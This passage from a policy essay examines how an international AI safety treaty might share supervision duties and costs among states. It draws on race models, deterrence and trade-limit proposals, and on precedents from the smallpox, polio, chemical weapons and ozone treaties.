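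When the rich player started with 6.25 and the poor player with 3.75, giving money produced more of the good than giving help in kind, mainly because each player wasted less on contributions that the other did not match. When they started with 8.25 and 1.75, help in kind worked better, because poor players spent part of any money they received on themselves. Rich players who could choose mostly gave in kind in both situations, even where money would have left them better off, perhaps because they wanted to control how the poor player used the aid.

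All the gifts in the experiment were unconditional. A treaty fund can pay a state after inspectors confirm that it is doing the work. This would remove much of the advantage that help in kind had between very unequal players. Very poor states may still need help at the start, since they cannot spend money they have not yet received.

Foreign specialists can test models, install monitoring equipment and train staff, but only the host government can license a developer, search its offices or prosecute it. Donors should be careful what they give, because a gift of a few thousand advanced chips might persuade a government to sign but also make its territory a place where someone could train a dangerous model. Access to a model or to computing that runs under supervision elsewhere carries less risk, and the donor can withdraw it if the recipient breaks its promises.

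### When recklessness itself pays

In the two-state example, the reluctant state objects only to the cost of safety. A government that hosts a serious AI competitor may also want the benefits of carelessness, such as an earlier product, higher tax revenue or a military lead. If carelessness is worth an extra R to the reluctant state, it will not accept a payment below 8 + R. The keen state will pay at most 24, so no deal is possible once R is above 16.

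In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyse a race in which this temptation is strong. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

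Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the probability is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

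Sharing benefits could have an effect similar to lower enmity, because a government that expects a good share of whatever its rival builds has less reason to take risks to build it first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study one version of this, a commitment by developers to share extremely large profits. Such a promise might work where a payment for inspection costs would be far too small, but the losers have to believe that the winner will keep its promise after winning.

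If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind does not dare to slow down. This suggests that inspectors could make a race worse if they reveal which country is ahead and there is no binding limit on what the countries do next. The result is not an argument against inspection under a treaty, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams have no agreement.

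*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the desire to win separately from other reasons for haste. In its illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, three companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to capability research, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 per cent. If the rule instead requires each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, five times the starting share, but does not otherwise limit its speed, the probability falls only to 53.6 per cent.

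On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Audits can reduce the risk, but Gan points out that each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up. States would have the same incentive under a treaty that paid for their inspections but did not address the competition between them. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

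Governments may overestimate what they would gain by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes rivals more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these papers are right, R is smaller than it looks, and good evidence about the dangers might do more than money to persuade reluctant states.

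Officials may not be persuaded, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly reports that people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to their position in the race, rather than to the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Support may therefore matter most to a country that is slightly behind, though its rivals will also be least willing to help such a country.

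### Threats made for payment

A state that is paid to be careful has a reason to look dangerous. In the two-state example, the reluctant state could threaten to make no effort. Carrying out the threat would reduce the level from 2 to 0 and both states' payoffs to 0, a loss of only 2 for the reluctant state but 18 for the keen state. If the two bargained from that point and divided the gains equally, the payment would be 24 instead of 16.

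North Korea's nuclear programme is the usual example. In March 1993 the country announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it removed fuel from a reactor that could supply plutonium for weapons. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, under which it would freeze its plutonium facilities and eventually dismantle them. In return it would receive two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

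Critics called this a reward for blackmail, and other governments could see that a state which had quietly met its obligations received no such offer. But the freeze on plutonium production held for about eight years. It ended after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The reactors were years behind schedule when the agreement collapsed, and nobody finished them. Both critics and defenders of the deal can find support in this record, because the deal gained time but also showed that a threat could win concessions.

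An AI treaty could reduce the temptation to hold out for more money by paying every eligible state according to a published formula, based on what inspection costs, before any of them has a dangerous project. The formula should not pay a state more because a developer there has crossed a capability threshold, since that would reward governments for letting developers cross it. These payments will not stop every threat. Other states may still prefer paying more to living with the risk from one reckless developer, and that developer's government will know this when it holds out.

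### Money that arrives late

Recipients also have reasons for distrust. Developed countries promised at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They provided $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, by the OECD's count, and first met the goal in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Much of the money came as loans, and some recipients and charities think the official figures overstate the help.

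If supervision of a developer with a 5 per cent annual risk of causing a catastrophe were similarly delayed by two years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be almost 10 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if supervision had begun on time.

Making the duty conditional on the money, as some climate commitments are, would therefore be dangerous. But if the duty is unconditional, the poorer state bears the whole burden of late payment and may respond by inspecting badly. Donors could avoid both problems by paying several years' costs into a fund before the duty takes effect. The fund would then release each instalment as the recipient met the duty, without waiting for a new vote in a donor's parliament.

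### Trade limits on uncertified states

Governments can also penalize states that stay outside the agreement. If refusing would cost the reluctant state 5 in lost trade, it will accept an equal duty for any payment above 3, instead of requiring more than 8. Combining pressure with payment can also win over a state with a stronger preference for recklessness, since a deal remains possible until R reaches 21.

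*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions that meet agreed standards of oversight. The government of each jurisdiction would license individual companies. Other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. In a stronger version, a state would have to adopt these trade limits in its own law before it could be certified.

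Certifying jurisdictions suits a single-actor risk fairly well. If one careless company can cause a whole country to lose its certificate, every exporter there has a reason to want that company under control. The stronger version also makes pressure depend less on a few powerful governments, because each new member extends the ban.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the scheme's proposed threshold is 10²⁴ operations of training compute, while other proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵. A lower threshold covers more developers, but more states then need working inspectorates to keep their certificates.

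These measures face practical objections. Customs officers cannot tell from a shipment of furniture whether an uncertified AI model designed it or planned its delivery. The ban covers civilian AI, so it would not apply to a government-run military laboratory. It also puts little pressure on a developer that does not need foreign sales. Smuggling can undo the limits on chip exports.

A poor state may fail certification because it lacks staff, and losing trade would then leave it with even less money to hire them. Help for such a state has to come before the penalty. A government that has refused a fair offer of help has less reason to object to being penalized.

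Enforcement has its own weak links. *Transnational Public Goods* classifies action against smuggling as a weaker-link good, because contraband can pass through whichever member guards its border worst. Checking compliance is easier because it depends mostly on the best effort. One country with good satellites can tell all the others which state has built a new data centre.

### What happens if the other side retaliates

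The most serious objection comes from research on linking trade to climate policy. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) note that Nordhaus assumed non-members would not retaliate. They find a promise not to retaliate unconvincing, because countries refrain from tariffs mainly when others do the same.

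If outsiders do retaliate, a state's decision depends on how many others have joined. Suppose there are eleven states, a tariff war with one partner costs each side 1, and staying outside the treaty saves a state 4. By joining, a state ends its tariff wars with the members and starts new ones with the outsiders. If five of the other ten are members, joining ends five tariff wars and starts five, so the state is better off by 4 if it stays outside. It gains from joining only if at least eight of the other ten are members. If staying outside saves it more than 10, it will stay outside even when all the others have joined.

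Trade pressure can therefore end in two ways, with every state in the agreement and trading freely, or with no state in it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested in a laboratory how groups choose between these outcomes. In one treatment, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to the public good for the whole group. In another, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Groups attempted the link more often when one vote was enough, but it succeeded more often when a large majority was required. Players did better overall under the majority rule.

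An AI treaty could copy this by delaying its trade limits until a stated number of important economies had ratified. The ozone treaty, which restricts trade with non-members, used a minimum number of ratifications in a similar way. Requiring ratification by most of these economies, rather than all, would also keep one hesitant government from blocking the treaty.

In the laboratory, success meant that most players cooperated. For a single-actor risk, even one state that successfully holds out may be too many, and the states most likely to hold out are hard to press. Few countries could refuse to trade with the United States or China for long, so trade limits would work best on the states that currently pose the least danger. Limits on those states could still be useful by stopping developers from moving to one that had rejected the treaty.

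### Deterrence

Powerful states that would ignore a loss of trade might still respond to military threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a deterrence system they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that saw a rival making a dangerous bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. Because each side would expect sabotage, neither would make such a bid.

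The proposal does not need the rival's consent, and it might hold back a government that no payment could satisfy. But it relies heavily on intelligence agencies, because a state has to notice the project in time, judge correctly that it has crossed a line and damage it without starting a war. From outside, a training run can look much like ordinary business, whereas the attack that nuclear deterrence threatens to answer is hard to mistake. Frequent sabotage would also encourage developers to bury, scatter or hide their computing, making the remaining projects harder to inspect.

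A milder form of deterrence is the threat to resume development if the other side breaks an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines when this threat is enough to sustain restraint between two leading AI powers. Each must have time to respond to a secret advance before it becomes decisive. In the paper's model, an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. Better monitoring and quicker responses help the agreement last.

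The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the need for time is a serious constraint, and two inspections a year would leave very little. The scheme also punishes racing with more racing. Under a nuclear test ban, one state can answer another's test with its own without destroying the world. But if the agreement exists because any reckless AI project could cause a catastrophe, answering one such project with a second adds to the danger, and a government that understands this may hesitate to carry out the threat.

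Both forms of deterrence suit a contest between a few large rivals who can watch each other. They are much less useful against a company using 8,000 rented chips in a state whose government hasn't noticed the company and doesn't want it there. Threats would not help that government find the company, but a team of trained inspectors might.

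## How treaties on disease, weapons and ozone have divided duties and support

Governments combined common duties with help for poorer states long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Every arrangement in this table except the last deals with dangers that can spread from one careless or badly prepared country.

| Arrangement | What every state should do | What differs | Who pays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
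| Smallpox campaign | Eliminate the disease at home | Help for countries that still have it | Affected countries two-thirds, donors a third | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Polio campaign | Eliminate the disease at home | Help for countries that still have it | Mostly donors, with a share from affected countries | Still endemic in two countries |
| International Health Regulations | Be able to detect and report outbreaks | Extra time on request | Mostly each state | Most states missed the deadlines |
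| Pandemic Agreement | Strengthen prevention and surveillance, as resources allow | No separate duties for groups of states | Largely unsettled | Not yet open for signature |
| Resolution 1540 | Keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors | Help on request | Each state, plus volunteers | Nearly all have reported, but controls vary |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Have no chemical weapons | Inspections, which depend on a state's factories | Owners pay for destruction, and members share other costs | Declared stocks gone by 2023, but Syria cheated |
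| Montreal Protocol | Phase out ozone-depleting chemicals | Later deadlines for developing countries | Developed countries, through a fund | About 99 per cent phased out |

### Smallpox

In 1958, when 60 per cent of the world's people lived in areas where smallpox was endemic, the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. WHO's members agreed but provided little money. In 1967 they began an intensified campaign with a budget of $2.4 million a year and split the cost according to WHO's scale of dues, as Miller, Barrett and Henderson explain in *Control and Eradication*.

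Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, gives the level of vaccination that eradication requires. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The disease dies out in a country once the immunised share of the population reaches

p = 1 − 1/R₀

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share is about 83 per cent. Every country has to reach that level.

The last country to act against a disease may have the weakest reason to do so. As other countries eliminate the disease, fewer infected travellers arrive, so the last country gains less from vaccinating its own people. A state with a dangerous AI developer has a somewhat stronger reason to act, because the developer threatens that state's own population however careful other states become.

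Poor countries were hardly reluctant to eradicate smallpox, though. According to Barrett's *Eradication versus control*, India gained about as much from eradication as the United States did, roughly $150 million a year, for an extra cost of about $17 million. India and many other countries had already tried to eliminate the disease but failed because they lacked the technical and managerial skills.

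Barrett puts international funding for smallpox eradication at about $100 million over ten years and the worldwide benefits at $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those benefits are worth $45 billion, or 450 times the funding. This ratio leaves out spending by the poor countries where smallpox was endemic, which Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* puts at $200 million, compared with $98 million from donors. On the full $298 million, the ratio would be about 150 to 1. Barrett's other paper gives 90 to 1.

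Once smallpox was eradicated, the United States no longer had to vaccinate its own population against it, which saved about $5 billion in present value. It could have paid the entire international cost of the campaign and gained 50 times what it spent. Yet the campaign was chronically short of money. WHO's members approved its first budget by only two votes, and in the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Much of the help came in kind, including more than a billion doses of vaccine from the Soviet Union. The United States gave more than any other country, but the campaign got enough money only after others, Sweden in particular, increased their contributions.

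In the last section's model, several keen states might each wait for another to pay. With smallpox eradication, one state had ample reason to pay alone, but the money still came late. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that success was not inevitable. An AI fund that relied on donors to recognise their own interest could also get its money late, especially since preventing a catastrophe produces no visible savings.

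### Polio

CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* notes that of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, only the one against smallpox has succeeded. In 1988 WHO's members set out to end polio by 2000, and in the early 2000s they still expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. The polio campaign has cost roughly $20 billion. Donors have provided most of the money, although Barrett found that even the poorest countries were paying a quarter to half the cost of local work.

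The results are impressive but incomplete. The world had an estimated 350,000 polio cases in 1988 and 52 wild polio cases in 2025, according to Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026). Pakistan had 31 of the 2025 cases, down from about 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). By early October 2026, it had reported six for the year. But Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October, twice its total for 2025. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan, the only other country where wild polio is still endemic.

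More money would probably not have solved the main problem. A government can accept both the duty and the money but lack the control or public trust to do the work everywhere. The Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan, and militants in Pakistan have killed vaccinators and the police who guard them. In 2011 the CIA made matters worse by using a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden.

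Polio cases have fallen by more than 99.9 per cent, sparing a great many children from paralysis, even though every country must keep vaccinating. Near-success against polio is therefore valuable in a way that near-success against a single-actor risk would not be.

### The International Health Regulations

WHO's members gave every state the same duties for outbreaks in general but provided little money to help meet them. The International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, bind 196 states. Each state must be able to detect outbreaks locally, assess urgent reports within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event may threaten other countries. Rich and poor states had to have the same core capacities by June 2012. A state could ask for two more years and, in exceptional circumstances, another two. Other states had to help with money and expertise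 only "to the extent possible".

About a fifth of states said they had met the 2012 deadline. By November 2014, 64 had told WHO that they had the capacities, 81 had asked for a second extension and 48 had not reported their status. Governments were assessing themselves, so the number that actually had the capacities may have been lower.

The world could have afforded better disease control. In 2012 the World Bank estimated that raising it to a good standard in 139 developing countries, for both people and animals, would cost between $1.9 billion and $3.4 billion a year. But nobody was required to provide that money, and the regulations contained no penalty for missing the deadline.

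The Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how much harm the gap could do. It began in Guinea in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014, when it was already spreading across borders. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had most of the 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. In July 2014 a traveller carried the virus from Liberia to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Nigerian health workers, many of them from the polio programme, traced hundreds of contacts and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases.

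Nigeria's success suggests that surveillance is a weaker-link good, since a prepared country can limit the damage from an unprepared one. It also shows that support for one purpose can help with another. Similarly, a state that trained inspectors to watch its data centres might be better able to investigate AI-assisted fraud.

However, formal capacity is a poor guide to performance. A 2019 index ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness, but more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19. The deadlines may therefore have been tied to the wrong measure, as well as being too demanding for poor states. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if compliance were judged by the number of inspectorates, without testing whether they could find a hidden training run.

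### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, developing countries asked for the new Pandemic Agreement to include common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate law, as well as extra time. Lian (2026), in *Operationalizing the CBDR-RC principle in the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, traces what happened to that proposal.

| Text | Differentiated responsibility |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | "Shared but differentiated responsibilities and capabilities", a new phrase |
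| November 2022 | The established principle, as a guide to the whole treaty |
| February 2023 | The principle, with richer states to do more "where appropriate" |
| June 2023 | Three options: keep it, weaken it or delete it |
| October 2023 | Only a reference to different capacities |
| March 2024 | The principle again, among the treaty's general principles |
| May 2024 | No mention among the general principles |
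| May 2025 (adopted) | Equity and solidarity, with recognition of different capacities |

African countries, Bangladesh, Brazil, China and others supported the principle. The United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and the European Union opposed it, arguing that it belonged to environmental law and that equity and solidarity already covered whatever was useful in it. Japan said it would never accept the principle in health law.

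Much of this dispute was about support. Developed countries wanted binding duties to watch for dangerous pathogens and share information about them quickly. In return, developing countries wanted equally binding duties on technology, local production and access to medicines. Namibia, for example, said that putting the principle into practice would require drug companies to share intellectual property and technology. Developing countries also asked for duties in proportion to their capacities.

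The agreement that WHO (2025) adopted gives rich and poor states the same prevention duties. Each party must strengthen prevention and surveillance, "taking into account its national circumstances", and must draw up and carry out plans "subject to the availability of resources". Lian calls this a one-size-fits-all model with weak promises of help. Lian is right about the help, but the qualifying phrases let states do different amounts. Because each government can largely decide what it can afford, a poor state may do less without receiving any money to do more, and a rich state can do less on the same grounds.

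For a single-actor risk, this would combine the worst features of both arrangements. The core duty would be weaker for any government that said it was short of money, and nobody would have to make up the shortfall.

The firmest promise of support is that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. Negotiators left the details to a later annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits.

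WHO's members are still negotiating the annex to the pandemic agreement. IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement* reports that a committee of members approved the agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, before the full assembly adopted it by consensus. But no state can sign the agreement until the assembly also adopts the annex. Members missed their first target, May 2026, and gave themselves another year. In July the African group and the European Union presented competing models, as Buder (2026) describes in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. Both include binding contracts, but members disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

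Talks in September brought the two sides closer on some points but produced no consensus, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. In November, members again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Developing countries had good reason to insist on this sequence, because they would have had less leverage to obtain vaccines once they had bound themselves to share pathogens. But as a result, the prevention duties still bind nobody a year and a half after adoption. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice about access to AI's benefits, and they might have less time.

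### Security Council Resolution 1540

The Security Council can avoid such delays by imposing duties on every UN member. It did so in April 2004, a few months after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. In October 2003, officials had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A manufacturer in Malaysia had made the parts, apparently without knowing their purpose, and the network had sent them through Dubai.

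Malaysia had no nuclear weapons programme, so a treaty that bound only nuclear states would not have covered the factory there. Resolution 1540 requires all states to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such activity, secure dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. Every state has the same duties, but the "appropriate" and "effective" controls the resolution requires take more work in a country with reactors or a large port than on a small island.

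The resolution recognises that some states need help and invites others "in a position to do so" to offer it. A committee passes requests to possible donors, but the council created no fund and no donor has to respond.

States had six months to report on what they had done. Two years after the resolution, 129 had reported and 62 had not, many of them in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. By 2022 about 185 had sent at least one report. This is good participation, but writing a report is much easier than building a customs service that can recognise a centrifuge part. Even Malaysia, which had the means and an embarrassing reason to act, did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

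Binding every state at once secured universal participation but did not give states the capacity to comply. The Security Council could impose the obligations because its five permanent members, all nuclear powers, wanted to keep these weapons from terrorists and gave up little themselves. They would be less likely to impose a rule on AI that restrained their own leading companies.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

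The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restrains even powerful states. It bars every member, rich or poor, from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons "under any circumstances". All but four UN members have joined. By July 2023, eight countries had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members that declared weapons must pay to destroy them. All members fund the inspectors, with shares based on the UN scale of assessments, so rich states pay far more. In Article XI, members promise to cooperate on the peaceful uses of chemistry, including trade in chemicals and equipment, but the article does not set up a fund like the one for ozone. Members stopped trading certain chemicals with non-members in 2000.

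Other governments helped when a possessor could not or would not pay for everything. The United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant in Russia and paid to destroy Albania's small stock. The convention originally required destruction by 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and might have taken even longer without help. Even the United States, which spent about $40 billion on its own programme, did not finish until 2023, partly because American communities objected to burning nerve agents nearby.

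The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates factories using thresholds much like those that governments might use for AI. Phosgene is a common industrial chemical that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and international inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. The limits for more dangerous chemicals are much lower. A country without such factories has little to declare, but the same rule will apply if a company builds one there.

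More than twenty years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, only about six in ten members had laws covering all the initial measures it requires. These laws matter even in states without a chemical industry, which may see no urgency in passing them, because a private group can build its own production plant. The sect Aum Shinrikyo did so in Japan, a rich, well-governed country that was not looking for one, and killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

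Syria is the clearest example of support without lasting compliance. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. More than twenty countries contributed money, ships or destruction facilities. They removed the declared chemicals within a year, but inspectors later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

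The operation was still worthwhile, because those 1,300 tonnes could have killed many more people.

### The Montreal Protocol

Protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate-effort problem, so its treaty could safely give some states more time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing countries.

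Developing countries used about 15 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986. If they had doubled their use while developed countries stopped theirs, the total would still have fallen by 70 per cent. Delay made the damage worse, but the Montreal Protocol could work long before the last country complied.

The grace period alone did not satisfy China and India, which expected to make millions of refrigerators. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into it according to the UN scale of assessments, and it covers the agreed extra cost to developing countries of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has spent more than $4 billion, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million.

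This sequence differs from the Pandemic Agreement's. Developed countries started cutting ozone-depleting substances while negotiators were still working out the money, and large developing countries then used their absence from the treaty to obtain that money. This approach is safer for ozone than for a single-actor risk, because a country that holds out for three years cannot destroy the ozone layer by itself in that time.

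The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to press countries to join. From 1990 members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products containing CFCs. South Korea, a large exporter, joined in 1992, partly to protect its markets. The parties also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The proposed import bans on goods made with uncertified AI would meet the same difficulty.

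By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls, and in 2022 scientists expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

The different deadlines led to smuggling. In the mid-1990s, factories in some countries could still legally make CFCs after developed countries had stopped, and smugglers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States. A more serious breach came after the final deadline. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, although the fund had paid China to end production. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply.

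It took several years to notice and stop this breach, yet it probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

### What these cases suggest about AI

The two major successes, smallpox eradication and ozone protection, both combined a common goal with substantial help for poor countries. The International Health Regulations and Resolution 1540 set equal duties without reliable help, and long delays and many reports followed. Support may explain the difference, though that conclusion is tentative.

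The division of duties and support was probably only one reason that efforts against smallpox and CFCs succeeded. Smallpox had no animal hosts, and health workers had a cheap vaccine that gave lasting protection. The companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes. David Pearce's *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003), a Times Higher Education review of Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*, credited the Montreal Protocol's success to large health benefits, modest costs for industrialised countries, payments to developing ones and the threat of trade sanctions. According to Pearce, Barrett thought it a mistake to copy these features in the Kyoto Protocol and expect similar success, because cutting greenhouse gases costs much more.

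AI is a harder case still, because a state with a leading AI company could gain a great deal from carelessness, while in most of the earlier cases a state gained almost nothing. No government profited from harbouring smallpox, and the two largest owners of chemical weapons had already agreed to stop making them by the time states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1980s CFCs brought DuPont, the largest producer, about $600 million a year, roughly 2 per cent of its revenue, whereas the AI campus at Horinger alone cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

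The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to a counterexample, because its inspectors have made thousands of visits to a large and profitable industry. Companies tolerated the inspections partly because they could still sell almost everything they made. This is an encouraging precedent for inspecting AI developers and for thresholds that apply in every country, but it is much weaker evidence on whether governments would accept a limit on the most profitable models.

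These arrangements also worked slowly. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, 23 years after the first signatures, and the United States took 26 years to destroy its chemical weapons under the convention. The ten-year grace period that worked for CFCs would be far too long for AI if training costs keep falling at close to the rates researchers have estimated.

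## What fairness and international law allow capability to change

Developing countries failed to get common but differentiated responsibilities into the final Pandemic Agreement, but they will probably ask for the principle again in talks on AI. It rests on two grounds, contribution to a problem and capability to deal with it. In climate policy, both grounds mostly point to the same countries, because those that burned the most coal and oil also became rich. For a risk that one developer could cause alone, contribution mainly affects who should pay, and capability mainly affects what other states can demand immediately. Neither does much to justify a lower standard of care.

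### Contribution and capability

The Rio Declaration of 1992 mentions both the pressure that developed countries put on the environment and the technology and money they have. The UN climate convention, negotiated at the same time, bases the principle on countries' capabilities and leaves out their contributions to environmental harm. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, explains that negotiators were more cautious about the convention because it would be legally binding. Some states have resisted the phrase "historical responsibility" ever since. It appears in only one decision under the climate treaties, from Cancún in 2010, when the Mexican chair gave delegates a text to accept or reject in the final hours.

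The International Court of Justice went further in 2025 by counting historical emissions as a ground for differentiation. But when the court explained how much care a state must take to prevent harm, it discussed capability and did not say whether contribution mattered. Rajamani calls the omission telling. Three judges criticised the court's caution, and one of them, Julia Sebutinde, thought the principle should have given developed countries additional obligations. Two others warned that differentiation was not a "get-out-of-jail card".

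There is a good reason to keep contribution out of the standard of care for a single-actor risk. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so emissions from 1900 still warm the planet. They also used up part of what the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature, so a country that emitted little can fairly claim more of what remains. A training run that ended safely in 2020 did not use up any such shared allowance. It may have left published methods, experienced engineers and downloadable models, which make it easier for others to build a dangerous system. That is a reason for the leaders' governments to help pay for supervision elsewhere, but it does not make a careless developer there any less dangerous.

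Suppose governments decided to tolerate a total annual risk of 1 per cent from ten states. A newcomer could reasonably claim the same 0.1 per cent as everyone else, and could insist that states taking more than their share cut back to make room. It could not fairly claim 5 per cent by pointing out that the leaders had once taken such risks, because that is five times the total for all ten states. The leaders' past contribution to the risk can justify asking them to do more than the common minimum, but not allowing the newcomer to do less.

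How much each country would pay depends heavily on whether shares are based on contribution or capability. Epoch AI's estimate of each country's share of new AI computing power since 2022 is a rough measure of contribution. The UN scale of assessments, which mainly reflects national income, is a common measure of capability. For 2025 to 2027 it sets the American share at 22 per cent and the Chinese share at 20.

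| Basis for sharing a fund of $1 billion a year | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new AI computing | $720 million | $100 million | $180 million |
| UN scale of assessments | $220 million | $200 million | $580 million |

Both governments, like everyone else, would have an obvious preference for how to share the cost, but they could argue about it for years without changing what any developer had to do.

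A state's capability limits what other states can demand of it immediately. A government cannot inspect data centres next month if it has no inspectors, and a treaty that required this would only produce false reports. Even a weak government can refuse to license large training runs until it has the staff to supervise them, though someone must still detect companies that never apply for a licence. Refusing costs the government little money, but the country may lose an industry, which is why equal duties can seem unfair.

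Some lawyers would add vulnerability as a third ground, since the countries most exposed to climate change have often done least to cause it. The court did not adopt this ground. Vulnerability hardly distinguishes between states if a catastrophe would reach all of them, but for attacks on shared software it would justify extra help for countries that are slow to install security patches.

### Where differential treatment should stop

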